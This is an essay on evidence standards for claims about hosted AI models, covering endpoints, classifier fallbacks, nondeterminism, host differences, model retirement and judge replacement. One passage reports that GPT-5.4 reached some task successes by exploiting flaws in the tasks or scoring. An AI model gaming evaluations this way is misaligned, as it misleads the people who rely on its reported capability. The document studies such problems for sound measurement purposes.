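# Evidence standards for claims about the behaviour of live third-party AI models

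## What exactly is tested when someone tests a hosted AI model?

A hosted AI model runs on computers its provider controls and answers requests sent over the internet. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. The model itself is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that the developer produced by training. The developers of most leading commercial systems do not publish this file. Researchers, journalists, consultants and government institutes still make claims about these systems, such as that one writes better code than another or that one refuses too many harmless questions. They usually reach these conclusions by sending text to a system and reading its replies.

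When a developer publishes a model's weights, testers can download them and run an offline test suite, which is a fixed set of tests on stored model files with recorded software. Anyone can run the same suite again later. When the weights are unpublished, testers have to use live measurement, which means testing a hosted endpoint that they do not control. An endpoint is the network address and model name to which they send a request and from which they receive the answer. People who say they are "testing Claude" or "testing GPT" are testing an endpoint, and many other components sit between it and the weights.

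### The path of one request

Suppose a tester wants to know how a hosted model answers the question "How much paracetamol can I give my four-year-old?"

The request starts in the tester's own code, which evaluators call the harness. It consists of the prompts, tools and control code through which a model does a task. For a single question, the harness may be only a template around the question, a setting for how much effort the model should spend, and a few lines that save the reply. The harness matters far more on longer jobs. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions, with which a model may finish a job that it never completes in a simpler harness. The tester can see and change everything at this stage, but if she uses someone else's software, she also takes on its conventions. For example,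 Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), logs a blocked request as "content_filter", while Anthropic's own interface labels the same event a "refusal".

Next the request may pass through a reseller, or through a gateway that forwards requests to models from several companies. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) lists four places to get the model, which Anthropic released that September: Anthropic's own platforms, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Providers can use different names for the same model. In AWS's documentation, the identifier for the older Claude Opus 4.8 starts with "anthropic.", a prefix that Anthropic's own platform does not use. An intermediary can also change settings or add filters, and the tester sees only what it passes back.

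The provider's router matches the requested model name to a specific version and picks a machine to run it. Some names are aliases, which the provider may point at a different version at any time. Others are snapshots, which are dated versions that the provider says it will keep fixed until it retires them. Only the provider can change which version a name refers to. The response includes a model name, but this is the provider's own report of what ran, and the tester usually has no direct way to check it.

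A test of a hosted model also tests its safeguards, which are the filters, classifiers and refusal training that limit what the model will do. A classifier is an automated check that sorts requests into allowed and suspect. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on Opus 5 and 5.5 run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so material that the user never typed can trigger them. The tester's own harness can also trigger them, because plenty of evaluation code asks the model to give its reasoning in a field of its output, a request that often leads to a block according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The provider sets the rules and thresholds and can change them without changing the model's weights. It also decides how much of this outsiders can see.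 In June 2026 Anthropic made the interventions on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, visible to users. WinBuzzer (2026) noted that this helps researchers see why an answer changed but also helps people who are trying to locate the detector.

A question can reach the model with other text around it. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's words ("You are a pharmacy assistant; always advise calling a doctor"), and tools let it do things such as search the web. Whoever builds the product writes the system prompt and chooses the tools. When a tester uses the programming interface directly, she makes these choices herself and may well use neither.

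The weights are used only at this stage, on a serving stack (the hardware, software and settings that run them and return their output). The provider controls all of it except a few settings. Help Net Security reports that developers using Opus 5.5 can adjust how much effort the model applies but cannot turn off its "thinking". The tester sees how long the answer took and how many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) it used, but not the machine that produced it. If she asks again, she may get a different answer, because generation usually involves some random choice.

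Filters may also check the answer while the model is generating it. On Anthropic's interface, a classifier can stop a reply partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the part they have already received.

The tester gets back text with a few labels attached: the name of the model that answered, the reason it stopped, and a token count. The labels matter because a blocked request on Anthropic's interface returns a success code and can contain no text, so a script that checks only for errors will record an empty reply as an answer. According to an Anthropic billing guide, the "refusal" label covers both blocks by a classifier and refusals by the model itself, so a study of how cautious a model is could easily count the two together. The tester has to check a second field, the category, to see which classifier blocked the request.

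### The programming interface and the app

Most published tests go through the API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, while most of the public uses an app. Both may run on the same model weights, but in the app the provider writes the system prompt, supplies the tools and memory, and picks the defaults.

Opus 5.5 can respond differently in Anthropic's apps and on the API. If a classifier flags a request in one of the apps, Anthropic by default re-runs it on a less capable model, shows a notice, and leaves the rest of the conversation on that model unless the user switches back. On the API, the flagged request is refused unless the developer has set up a similar fallback. The same question can therefore get an older model's answer in the app and no answer on the API. Both results are correct, but one can't be substituted for the other. A hospital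 that builds a patient chatbot on the API, with its own instructions and tools, would have a third product.

OpenAI has responded to this gap by asking outside evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because people are likely to use the models there. That makes sense for coding, but a reader would learn little from it about the paracetamol question.

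### One name, several models

The company Artificial Analysis tests models and ranks them by a composite score, its Intelligence Index. In September 2026, the top entry was *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, with a score of 58. "Max" is the effort setting. "With fallback" means that when a safeguard blocked Opus 5.5, another model could answer instead, and its answer would count towards the score.

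Anthropic states that the fallback runs only when a safety classifier declines a request. If the service is overloaded or the tester has sent too many requests, she gets the error. The developer can name up to three substitute models, or choose "default" and let Anthropic pick one according to the kind of risk flagged. The words "Default Fallback" in the listing's longer title suggest that it uses the default. In the apps, flagged cybersecurity requests go from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, while flagged requests about biology or about building frontier language models go to Opus 5. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning and does not send them to a substitute. If the API's default follows the same routes, a score under this one name can combine answers from three models. Anthropic does not include each model's default routes in the API's model list, and it describes its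 recommendations as subject to change.

A single reply can also come from two models. When a classifier interrupts a reply that is streaming, the substitute continues from the text already written. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, Anthropic may send later turns straight to the substitute without trying Opus 5.5. Those turns lack the usual handoff marker because no model declined them. To know which model wrote what, a tester has to read the usage record for every turn.

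How much this matters depends on the questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, the fallback was used on about 8% of tasks across the Index, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it was used on 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a set of realistic office tasks. Anthropic reported an average of under 5% of sessions. For the later Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported about 4% of output tokens. These figures don't show a trend, because tasks, sessions and tokens are different units.

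To my mind there is nothing improper about a blended score.

The number measures what a customer gets with the fallback switched on, and Artificial Analysis put that condition in the name. The number becomes misleading when someone repeats it without the condition.

### Observation, measurement and claim

An observation is the set of outputs that an endpoint returned to specific requests on specific dates. A measurement is a number computed from those outputs by a rule. A claim is a statement about the model. Reports often present a claim as if it followed directly from the observation.

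The rule for scoring refusals can affect a result more than the model's outputs do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8's answers replaced refusals. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the model scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The overall Vals Index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. The two GPQA figures could be cited for opposite claims about Fable 5's ability in science. The first measures a service made of two models, while the second measures how often one endpoint itself answered correctly. Neither measures how well the Fable 5 weights would do on the questions that the classifiers withheld from them.

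Human judgement also affects the result. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete at a given level of reliability. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's raw successes implied a horizon of roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the task or the scoring, and excluding them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

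A model's score can stay the same even when the test changes. The September score of 58 for Opus 5.5 came from version 4.3.2 of the Index, which combined ten evaluations. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5, which dropped three of the ten, added two others and revised several more. Opus 5.5 again scored 58, this time under the shorter name "Claude Opus 5.5 (max)", which doesn't show whether the fallback was on. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the new score as a weighted average over nine evaluations, some graded by software tests and others by a language model.

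A test has construct validity if it measures what the resulting claim is about. In *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to define what they mean to measure before they run a test, partly because the definition limits what they may claim afterwards.

A high score on a multiple-choice medical exam is weak evidence of what a model tells a frightened parent asking for medical advice. No such measurement amounts to certification, which requires an independent body and a defined scheme with stated requirements.

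### "Model X gives unsafe medical advice"

This claim is invented, but sentences like it are common, and a careful study could lie behind one. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the context of use it applies to, the model version, the settings and any system prompts. For this sentence, a reader would need at least the following facts before knowing what it says:

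- Which endpoint the testers used, whether its name was an alias or a snapshot, and whether they reached it through the provider's API, a reseller or the consumer app.
- Which model wrote each answer. On Opus 5.5 everyday health questions stay with that model, but some toxicology questions go to Opus 5, so a study of overdoses might partly describe an older model.
- The dates of the test.
- The system prompt, the tools and the effort setting. A model with web search and instructions to be careful may answer quite differently from one with neither.
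- What the testers asked, in which languages, and in whose voice: an ordinary patient's, a doctor's, or that of someone trying to provoke a bad answer.
- What "unsafe" means. A wrong dose surely counts. A missing warning might, and so might a refusal to answer somebody who needs help quickly.
- Who or what judged the answers, and whether a clinician checked any judgements that a language model made.
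- How many answers were unsafe, out of how many, and whether the same question produced an unsafe answer every time or once in twenty.
- What the testers compared the model with, if anything: another model, a search engine, a nurse on a telephone line.
- Whether the testers had any tie to the provider or to a competitor.

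## Why do results from a live endpoint differ from those of an offline test suite?

Even if the testers behind the medical claim recorded every fact on that list, they would probably get some different answers when they sent the same questions to the same endpoint an hour later.

An offline suite avoids much of this because one team controls every part of the system. The team stores the weights, the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. It also keeps the prompts and scoring code, and records the version of the inference engine (the program that runs the weights) and the type and number of chips. The table compares this setup with a live test of a model whose weights are unpublished.

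| Component | Offline suite | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed, as a stored file | Can only record the model name that the provider reports |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Fixed, stored with the weights | Cannot see, apart from a count of tokens |
| Inference engine and numerical precision | Fixed | Cannot see |
| Chips, and how many requests run together | Fixed | Cannot see |
| Prompts and tools | Fixed | Can fix what she sends; cannot see text that the provider adds |
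| Temperature, random seed and output limit | Fixed | Can fix where the provider allows it |
| Safeguards | Refusal training only, unless the team adds filters | Can only record refusals and their labels; cannot see the rules |
| Scoring | Fixed | Can fix, unless the judge is also a hosted model |

The "cannot see" rows apply to many services. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 inference engines in use or on offer in January 2026. People can run 121 of them on their own machines, 51 are proprietary managed platforms, and 28 pass requests on to other services. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's chatbot comparison site, says that the site's team cannot verify whether a closed model's reply comes from the model alone or also from extra processing, routing or tools.

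### Random choice and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one it computes a score, $z_i$, for every token that could come next, and the serving stack turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the formula spreads probability across the tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first token has a probability of 73%. At 0.5 its probability is 88%, and at 0.1 it is more than 99.9%. The serving stack then draws a token at random according to these probabilities.

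*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) advises testers to run each case several times at the same temperature. It also suggests fixing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, if the provider supports that. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, found that wrong settings explained many of the odd benchmark scores its users reported. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode, so testers cannot change it there.

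### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

On nearly all hosted services, the same question can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero. The sampling formula divides by the temperature, so at zero the software instead takes the token with the highest score, without a random draw, which should make the answer the same every time.

The difference starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, suppose a machine keeps three digits and rounds after every addition. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and stores 1,230. When it adds another 4, the total is still 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which it stores as 1,240.

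Chips round the results as they add numbers, so the order of the additions can change the total. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals. A model's scores come from very long sums, often in a 16-bit format called BF16, which rounds 1.00012 to 1.

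Something must still change the order of additions from one request to the next. A common explanation is that a graphics chip runs thousands of calculations in parallel and adds the results in whatever order they finish. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this explanation, attributing the order to thread scheduling. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, noting that the operations a model uses to produce text rarely depend on which calculation finishes first. If a chip repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results agree to the last bit.

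One explanation is batch size. An inference engine processes requests from several users together in a batch, which uses the chip more efficiently. Each core on the chip can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each long sum among several cores and combine the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, which can change how the result is rounded. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their traffic can alter the rounding in a tester's answer even though none of their text reaches it.

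*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by the LMSYS team behind another inference engine, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of nondeterminism. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats batch size as the cause of variation when a model runs on a single chip.

These rounding differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The engine picked a different word, and everything after it could differ too, because each token depends on the ones before it.

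A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting, with 1,000 tokens for each answer. The lab got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

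The team then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, with batch-invariant ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were identical. This is good evidence for the batch-size explanation, but it doesn't show how much any commercial service varies, because the team ran an open model on software it controlled. The 80 distinct texts also wouldn't necessarily receive different scores, since a marker checking the birthplace would probably accept both versions.

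*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), however, cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero. Providers could remove this source of variation, but their models would respond more slowly. In a separate trial with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with its improved batch-invariant set-up and 26 seconds with the ordinary one.

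### Different hosts of the same weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies may offer it as a hosted service, and their endpoints can score differently on the same test. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints that serve gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The highest and lowest scores differed by 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and by 4.8 points on a composite measure of quality. Two endpoints chosen at random would usually be closer.

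*Why benchmarking is hard* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran five open models through different hosts on GPQA Diamond and found that every model's scores differed between hosts. The widest comparison covered 15 hosts for GLM-4.6, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some of the spread must be chance, because the test has only 198 questions. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, average scores from 74% to 80% were still statistically indistinguishable. Epoch AI also counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it normally avoids in its published scores, so its figures partly measure reliability. However, it also found specific faults that chance doesn't explain.

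One possible cause is quantisation, which means storing the weights at lower precision, for example with 8 bits per number instead of 16. It saves memory and money but can make answers worse. The *compar:IA* team tried to avoid heavily quantised versions but says that some hosts may serve them without explicitly disclosing it. The programmer Simon Willison observes that even knowing a host's quantisation isn't necessarily enough to predict how the model will perform. Moonshot AI uses AIME 2025 to check other companies' versions of Kimi because long answers expose quantisation damage that short tests miss.

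Hosts also set different limits on context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that two providers with the same number of models can differ in context windows, model variants and protocols. Output limits vary as well. Epoch AI dropped some hosts from its gpt-oss-120B test because the model needs more than 32,000 tokens to do GPQA Diamond properly and those hosts didn't allow that many. It also found that three hosts cut replies off below their advertised limit, even when the request allowed longer replies.

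Differences in chat templates can cause errors that are hard to notice. A model learns one exact format for turns and tool requests during training, and if a host uses a different one, the model may still write fluently but fail to call a tool correctly. The vLLM engine's developers found this problem with Kimi K2, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* tells users to choose copies of the model with updated templates. Bugs can also change results. When Epoch AI accessed gpt-oss through the reseller OpenRouter, one host didn't receive the correct reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed equally well at "low", "medium" and "high". A reader of those results might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help gpt-oss.

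Finally, a host can add its own filters to a model's inputs or outputs. If two hosts of the same open model refuse different numbers of medical questions, the filters may explain the entire difference.

Some of the gap comes from settings the tester left at their defaults. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) ran the same models and benchmarks on several inference engines. The choice of engine alone produced a variance in scores of 0.00074. Sampling noise raised the variance to 0.00112, and each engine's default settings raised it to 0.00190. For scores between 0 and 1, these variances correspond to standard deviations of about 2.7, 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. A tester can remove the increase from default settings by setting every available option explicitly.

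### When a fault looks like a weak model

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers many of these problems in its July 2026 guidance under the heading of degraded serving. It warns that quantisation, engine bugs, misconfigured chat templates and changes on the provider's side can alter a model's behaviour in ways that an average score hides. It considers the risk particularly high for evaluators who host a model themselves, though it also exists with commercial hosts. It recommends first running a small exploratory set of questions, checking that the results are broadly consistent with the developer's or other published scores, and investigating any substantial discrepancy.

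This advice is sensible but limited. The same document suggests two to five items for an exploratory set. Five questions will reveal a host that returns empty replies or garbled text, but they can't distinguish a model that gets 90% right from one that gets 80%, and many differences between hosts are smaller than that. A larger set would help. For a closed model, the published score may also come from the developer's own endpoint with settings that outsiders don't have, so a mismatch may have causes other than degraded serving.

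The tester's own software can also cause the difference. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) audits Sarkar's own study, which had asked hosted models to describe the structure of prompts in JSON, a machine-readable format. An earlier version had called the models of two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, "structurally inaccessible". Sarkar later noticed that the study's software timed out after 60 seconds and logged any slower answer as a failed connection. Sarkar withdrew the finding, but the provider had by then retired the models, so nobody could confirm the cause.

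Sarkar also tested output limits by sending one prompt to eleven hosted models twice, first with a limit of 1,500 tokens and then with 8,000. Eight of the models ran out of tokens at the lower limit and returned invalid JSON, but all eight returned valid JSON at the higher one. Someone who had run only the first test could have reported that most current models can't follow a simple formatting instruction.

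The reasoning that many current models write before they answer only loosely explains why they hit the limit. GLM-5.2 passed under both limits and wrote about 4,400 characters of reasoning when it had room, while gpt-oss-20b wrote about 1,500 and still failed under the tight one. Sarkar doesn't claim to know the mechanism. The test also used a single prompt and an artificial limit, since the original study had set none, so "eight of eleven" doesn't estimate how often this happens elsewhere. The error is easy to catch because each cut-off reply was labelled as having stopped because of its length. A harness that saves this label can distinguish truncated replies from wrong ones.

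### Offline runs vary too

Offline scores also vary with hardware and batch size, so an offline score shouldn't be treated as the true one and the live score as a noisy copy. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models at temperature zero in twelve configurations, combining two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. In BF16, a 16-bit number format, the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across configurations on AIME 2024, a short set of competition problems. On the longer MATH500 set, it was 1.04 points. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the variation almost disappeared. The researchers recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero.

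The choice of engine can matter more. Pape and colleagues compared five engines with a reference implementation, keeping the weights, settings and chip constant. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a DeepSeek model scored 78.47% on the reference and 61.87% on the Ollama engine. That was the largest gap in their main experiment; the largest on a different type of chip was 17.2 points. Another model, Qwen3 4B, varied by only 0.38 points on the same questions. In 19 of 20 comparisons, changing the engine did not change the ranking of the models, and the exception involved two models with similar scores. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to prompts designed to break its safeguards also varied between engines, by 8.9 points. Pape and colleagues searched 35,000 machine-learning publications and found that authors rarely report which engine they used. Without that information, an offline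 result may be no easier to reproduce than a live one.

An offline test can be perfectly repeatable and still measure a system that nobody uses. Pape and colleagues processed one request at a time at temperature zero to isolate the effect of the engine. That design suited their question, but a busy commercial service batches its requests. Testing Kimi's thinking mode offline at temperature zero uses a configuration that Moonshot AI's own API doesn't permit. Offline runs of bare weights also leave out the provider's filters and system prompt, which may determine whether a parent gets any answer about paracetamol. The International Network asks evaluators to match the conditions of real use as far as is practical.

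### Choosing a method, and adding a control

Offline testing is better for finding causes. If a hospital wants to know whether a longer system prompt reduces dosing errors in an open model, it can change only the prompt and attribute most of the difference in errors to that change. Offline testing is also better for checking someone else's result, provided they recorded the inference engine and hardware. Live testing is better for finding out what users of a service received during the measurement window, including the effects of its filters and faults.

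A live study can gain some of the strengths of an offline one by running an open-weight model locally as a control. The team stores the control's weights and software, sends the control the same questions as the live endpoint at the same times and through the same harness, and scores both sets of answers the same way.

Suppose a team tests an endpoint alongside a control model that it runs itself, and the endpoint gives unsafe answers to 4% of medical questions in the morning and 9% in the evening. If the control stays at 6%, the harness and scoring probably worked the same way both times, and the difference comes from the endpoint or from chance. If the control's rate also rises, the team should suspect its own test setup first. The judge is a likely cause because it is often another hosted model, and the team can check by having it rescore the saved morning answers. With batch-invariant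 kernels and a temperature of zero, the control's answers should be identical in both runs, so any change in its score would have to come from elsewhere in the test.

The team can also test a commercially hosted copy of the same open weights. The gap between the local and hosted scores gives an estimate of the effect of hosting, but only for that model at that host. Epoch AI found that the effect varied between models, and that hosts served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. The team therefore cannot subtract the gap from a closed model's score to work out how its weights would score alone.

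The self-hosted control needs checking before anyone relies on it, given the International Network's warning about such models, and developers' published scores help with this. Moonshot AI lists its results for Kimi K2.6 with the temperature and output limit used for each, for example 98.4% on AIME 2025 with up to 98,304 tokens per answer. A full run of its checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, which is beyond many small teams. A much smaller open model is enough if the team only wants to catch faults in the harness and the scoring. To identify quantisation at a particular host, the team needs a correct local copy of that host's model. According to Epoch AI, it also needs to know which engine the host runs and have access to settings such as the random seed, which not every host offers.

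## What happens to a published result when the hosted model changes or is withdrawn?

A control helps only while the endpoint exists and behaves as it did during the study. Providers update and retire models and change how they serve them, sometimes within weeks. Readers may then be unable to test a finding on the model it describes. How much the finding is still worth depends on what changed and what the researchers kept.

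### A Gemma alias returns empty replies

In *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard*, Bae, Kil and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model really gains in machine translation when its prompt includes a list of the people named in the document. They tested four models on 300 documents from the *Seungjeongwon Ilgi*, a daily record that Korea's royal secretariat kept from 1623 to 1910. The most accurate model was Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, which they accessed through a commercial service under the alias gemma-4-26b-a4b-it.

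In the original run the endpoint returned a translation for all 300 documents, with an output limit of 2,048 tokens. Later in the study, with identical code, settings and prompts, the average reply fell from 244 characters to 34, and 185 of the 300 replies were empty. The model had started writing out reasoning before it translated, and the reasoning counted towards the output limit. In the empty replies, the reasoning had used up the whole limit. The same thing happened when Sarkar deliberately set a tight limit, but here the testers had changed nothing.

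The team tried three settings to switch the reasoning off, but the service rejected all of them, so they could only raise the token limit. At 8,192 tokens, most of the translations came back, but 34 documents still failed. The model wrote more than 19,000 characters of reasoning on each of those and did not finish within 500 seconds, even with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

Bae and colleagues kept Gemma 4 in the study with less data. Its runs under the three conditions they compared finished 300, 266 and 254 documents, and only 240 documents had results for all three. The team also drew a second sample of 300 documents to check their findings, but they left out Gemma 4, the strongest model in the study, because they could no longer repeat its original run. Its results were therefore not replicated. If the complete run of 300 dates from before the endpoint changed and the other two from after,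 any difference between them may partly reflect that change.

This evidence doesn't show that the weights changed, since a new serving default could produce the same symptoms. Someone who compared only the average scores might have concluded that Gemma 4 had become much worse at translating Korean records, when most of the "bad translations" were blank.

### The same test over eighteen months

The best-known study of change over time compared ChatGPT's answers in March and June 2023. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, tested OpenAI's models over 18 months, up to December 2025, using the same prompts and test set throughout. They asked each model to predict a material's band gap, the energy an electron needs before the material can conduct electricity, from its chemical formula alone. The table gives each model's average error in electronvolts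 (eV) and the largest difference between that average and its error on any one date.

| Model | Average error (eV) | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| GPT model with extra training on the task | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

A deviation of 43%, or about 0.8 eV for GPT-4o, can change a model's rank. If GPT-4o did worse than usual on the extreme date, its error was about 2.7 eV, which is worse than GPT-3.5's average. If it did better than usual, its error was about 1.1 eV, which is better than GPT-4's average. A team that tested only on that date could have published a different ranking from a team that tested a month earlier, even if both did the work correctly.

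Venugopal and colleagues attribute the GPT-4o figure to an endpoint change on 20 November 2024, which shifted the model's performance within a day. They call the change undocumented, but it isn't clear that it was, because they also cite OpenAI as their source for it, and OpenAI released a GPT-4o snapshot with that date in its name.

The smaller deviations are harder to interpret. The researchers used a low temperature and ran each question ten times, but they accept that some of the variation may be random. The largest deviation also tends to grow as a team adds test dates, because each date is another chance of an odd result. A 9% deviation is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 changed. The sudden jump in GPT-4o, on a date when something is known to have happened, is much stronger evidence of a change.

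They advise reporting the exact version string and the date of each evaluation. For work that needs stable predictions for years, such as a regulatory submission, they suggest that open-weight models with frozen files may be better, even though these models take more computing power to run.

### When the endpoint is gone

A retirement is easier to notice than a change in behaviour. Sarkar measured a set of hosted open models between 30 May and 11 June 2026 and queried them all again on 17 August. Ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available. The provider had withdrawn three on 16 June, five days after the measurements ended, and the other seven on 15 July. Each request to a retired model returned an error with the retirement date.

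Four of the ten came from the study's main table, which ranked eight models by how well their repeated answers to the same request agreed. Those four included the top two, whose order Sarkar had already found to be uncertain. The first-placed model, minimax-m2.1, had usable results on only 3 prompts, and the second, gemma3:12b, on 22. When Sarkar redrew the set of prompts at random thousands of times, each of the two kept its place in only 68% of the draws. Running more prompts would reduce that uncertainty, but nobody can now do so for these models on that service. The finding about last place is much more secure. The model there, gpt-oss:120b, kept its position in 99% of the draws, and the provider still offered it in August.

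Because these models have published weights, another team could in principle run some of them itself. But it would be using a new serving stack, so a different result wouldn't show that the original was wrong. Outsiders can't run a closed model at all once its provider retires it. As Sarkar points out, Johnson and Obradovich reported in 2024 that they could no longer resubmit the prompts from their published study because OpenAI had withdrawn the model they used.

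Much of the study remained usable because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, from which anyone can recompute several of its analyses. Sarkar also used them to investigate a new question without sending new requests. The prompts contained marked rules that the models were supposed to copy, so Sarkar could compare the saved answers with the originals. About one in five of the items that the models labelled as copied matched nothing marked in the prompt. The ranking alone would not have shown that a model could be consistent and still be wrong.

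The archive lacks raw outputs for one model because its run took place before Sarkar's software started saving them. The saved files also aren't enough to determine why the DeepSeek requests failed, since a failed request leaves no answer to reread.

### When the judge is replaced

Many studies use a language model to judge the answers. That model is often hosted by a provider, who can change or withdraw it even when the tested models are fixed files on the researchers' own computers.

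Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, ran into the problem of withdrawn models when they tried to reproduce three benchmarks of mental-health support. One of them, MentalChat16K, uses judge models to rate each answer from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including empathy and safety. The ten models under test all had published weights, and the researchers could run them locally. However, OpenAI and Google had retired the two original judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, so the team replaced them with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

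The new judges gave lower scores on nearly every quality. The drops were largest for active listening, empathy and a "holistic" approach, and smaller for safety and open-mindedness. Someone comparing the new scores with the old ones could easily have thought the models had become colder.

Sprigler and colleagues write that the judged answers were identical, but they also list settings for generating those answers and mention that six of 2,000 generations failed. This suggests that they may have generated new answers, in which case part of the drop could come from the answers and not from the judges. They report this test for only one of the three benchmarks.

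The two new judges are easier to compare because both scored the same new set of answers. For active listening, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an older model called Samantha-V1.11 an average of 3.13, while GPT-4.1 gave it 4.81. For the highest-scoring model, a version of Mistral, the averages were 7.12 and 7.11. The judges differed by 1.68 points on one model and 0.01 on the other, so no single correction can convert one judge's scores into the other's.

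Rankings changed less than scores. Both judges put the same model first and the same model last for active listening. On answers from CounselBench, another of the benchmarks, the judges used for all three benchmarks produced the same overall order: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and, last, answers written by people. Because every judge was a language model, this agreement doesn't show that they were right to rank the human answers last.

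A team can prepare for the withdrawal of a judge model by saving the answers it scored. While the old judge is still available, the team can have both it and its replacement score the same saved answers, then publish the two sets of results side by side. After the withdrawal, the team can only compare new scores with those the old judge has already produced.

Open weights do not remove the problem if the original record is vague. On the third benchmark, MentalBench, some scores for three open models changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Sprigler and colleagues suspect that the current versions differ from those in the original study. They asked its authors where the model files had come from but received no reply. Another possible cause is the output limit, which was listed as 512 tokens for every answering model except Gemini. All three models usually write reasoning before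 they answer, so they may have reached the limit before finishing, as Gemma 4 did.

### Faults in the service and edited instructions

Sometimes a provider changes an endpoint without meaning to. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September of that year, although the weights stayed the same.

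One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for a longer context window. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The other two bugs disrupted the choice of tokens. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other could make the software miss the most probable next token.

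The routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. If a tester had sent the same medical question 20 times during that hour, most of her replies might have come from misconfigured servers, while a colleague with another account might have received none from them. Each would have seen consistent results and could have taken the consistency as a sign of reliability.

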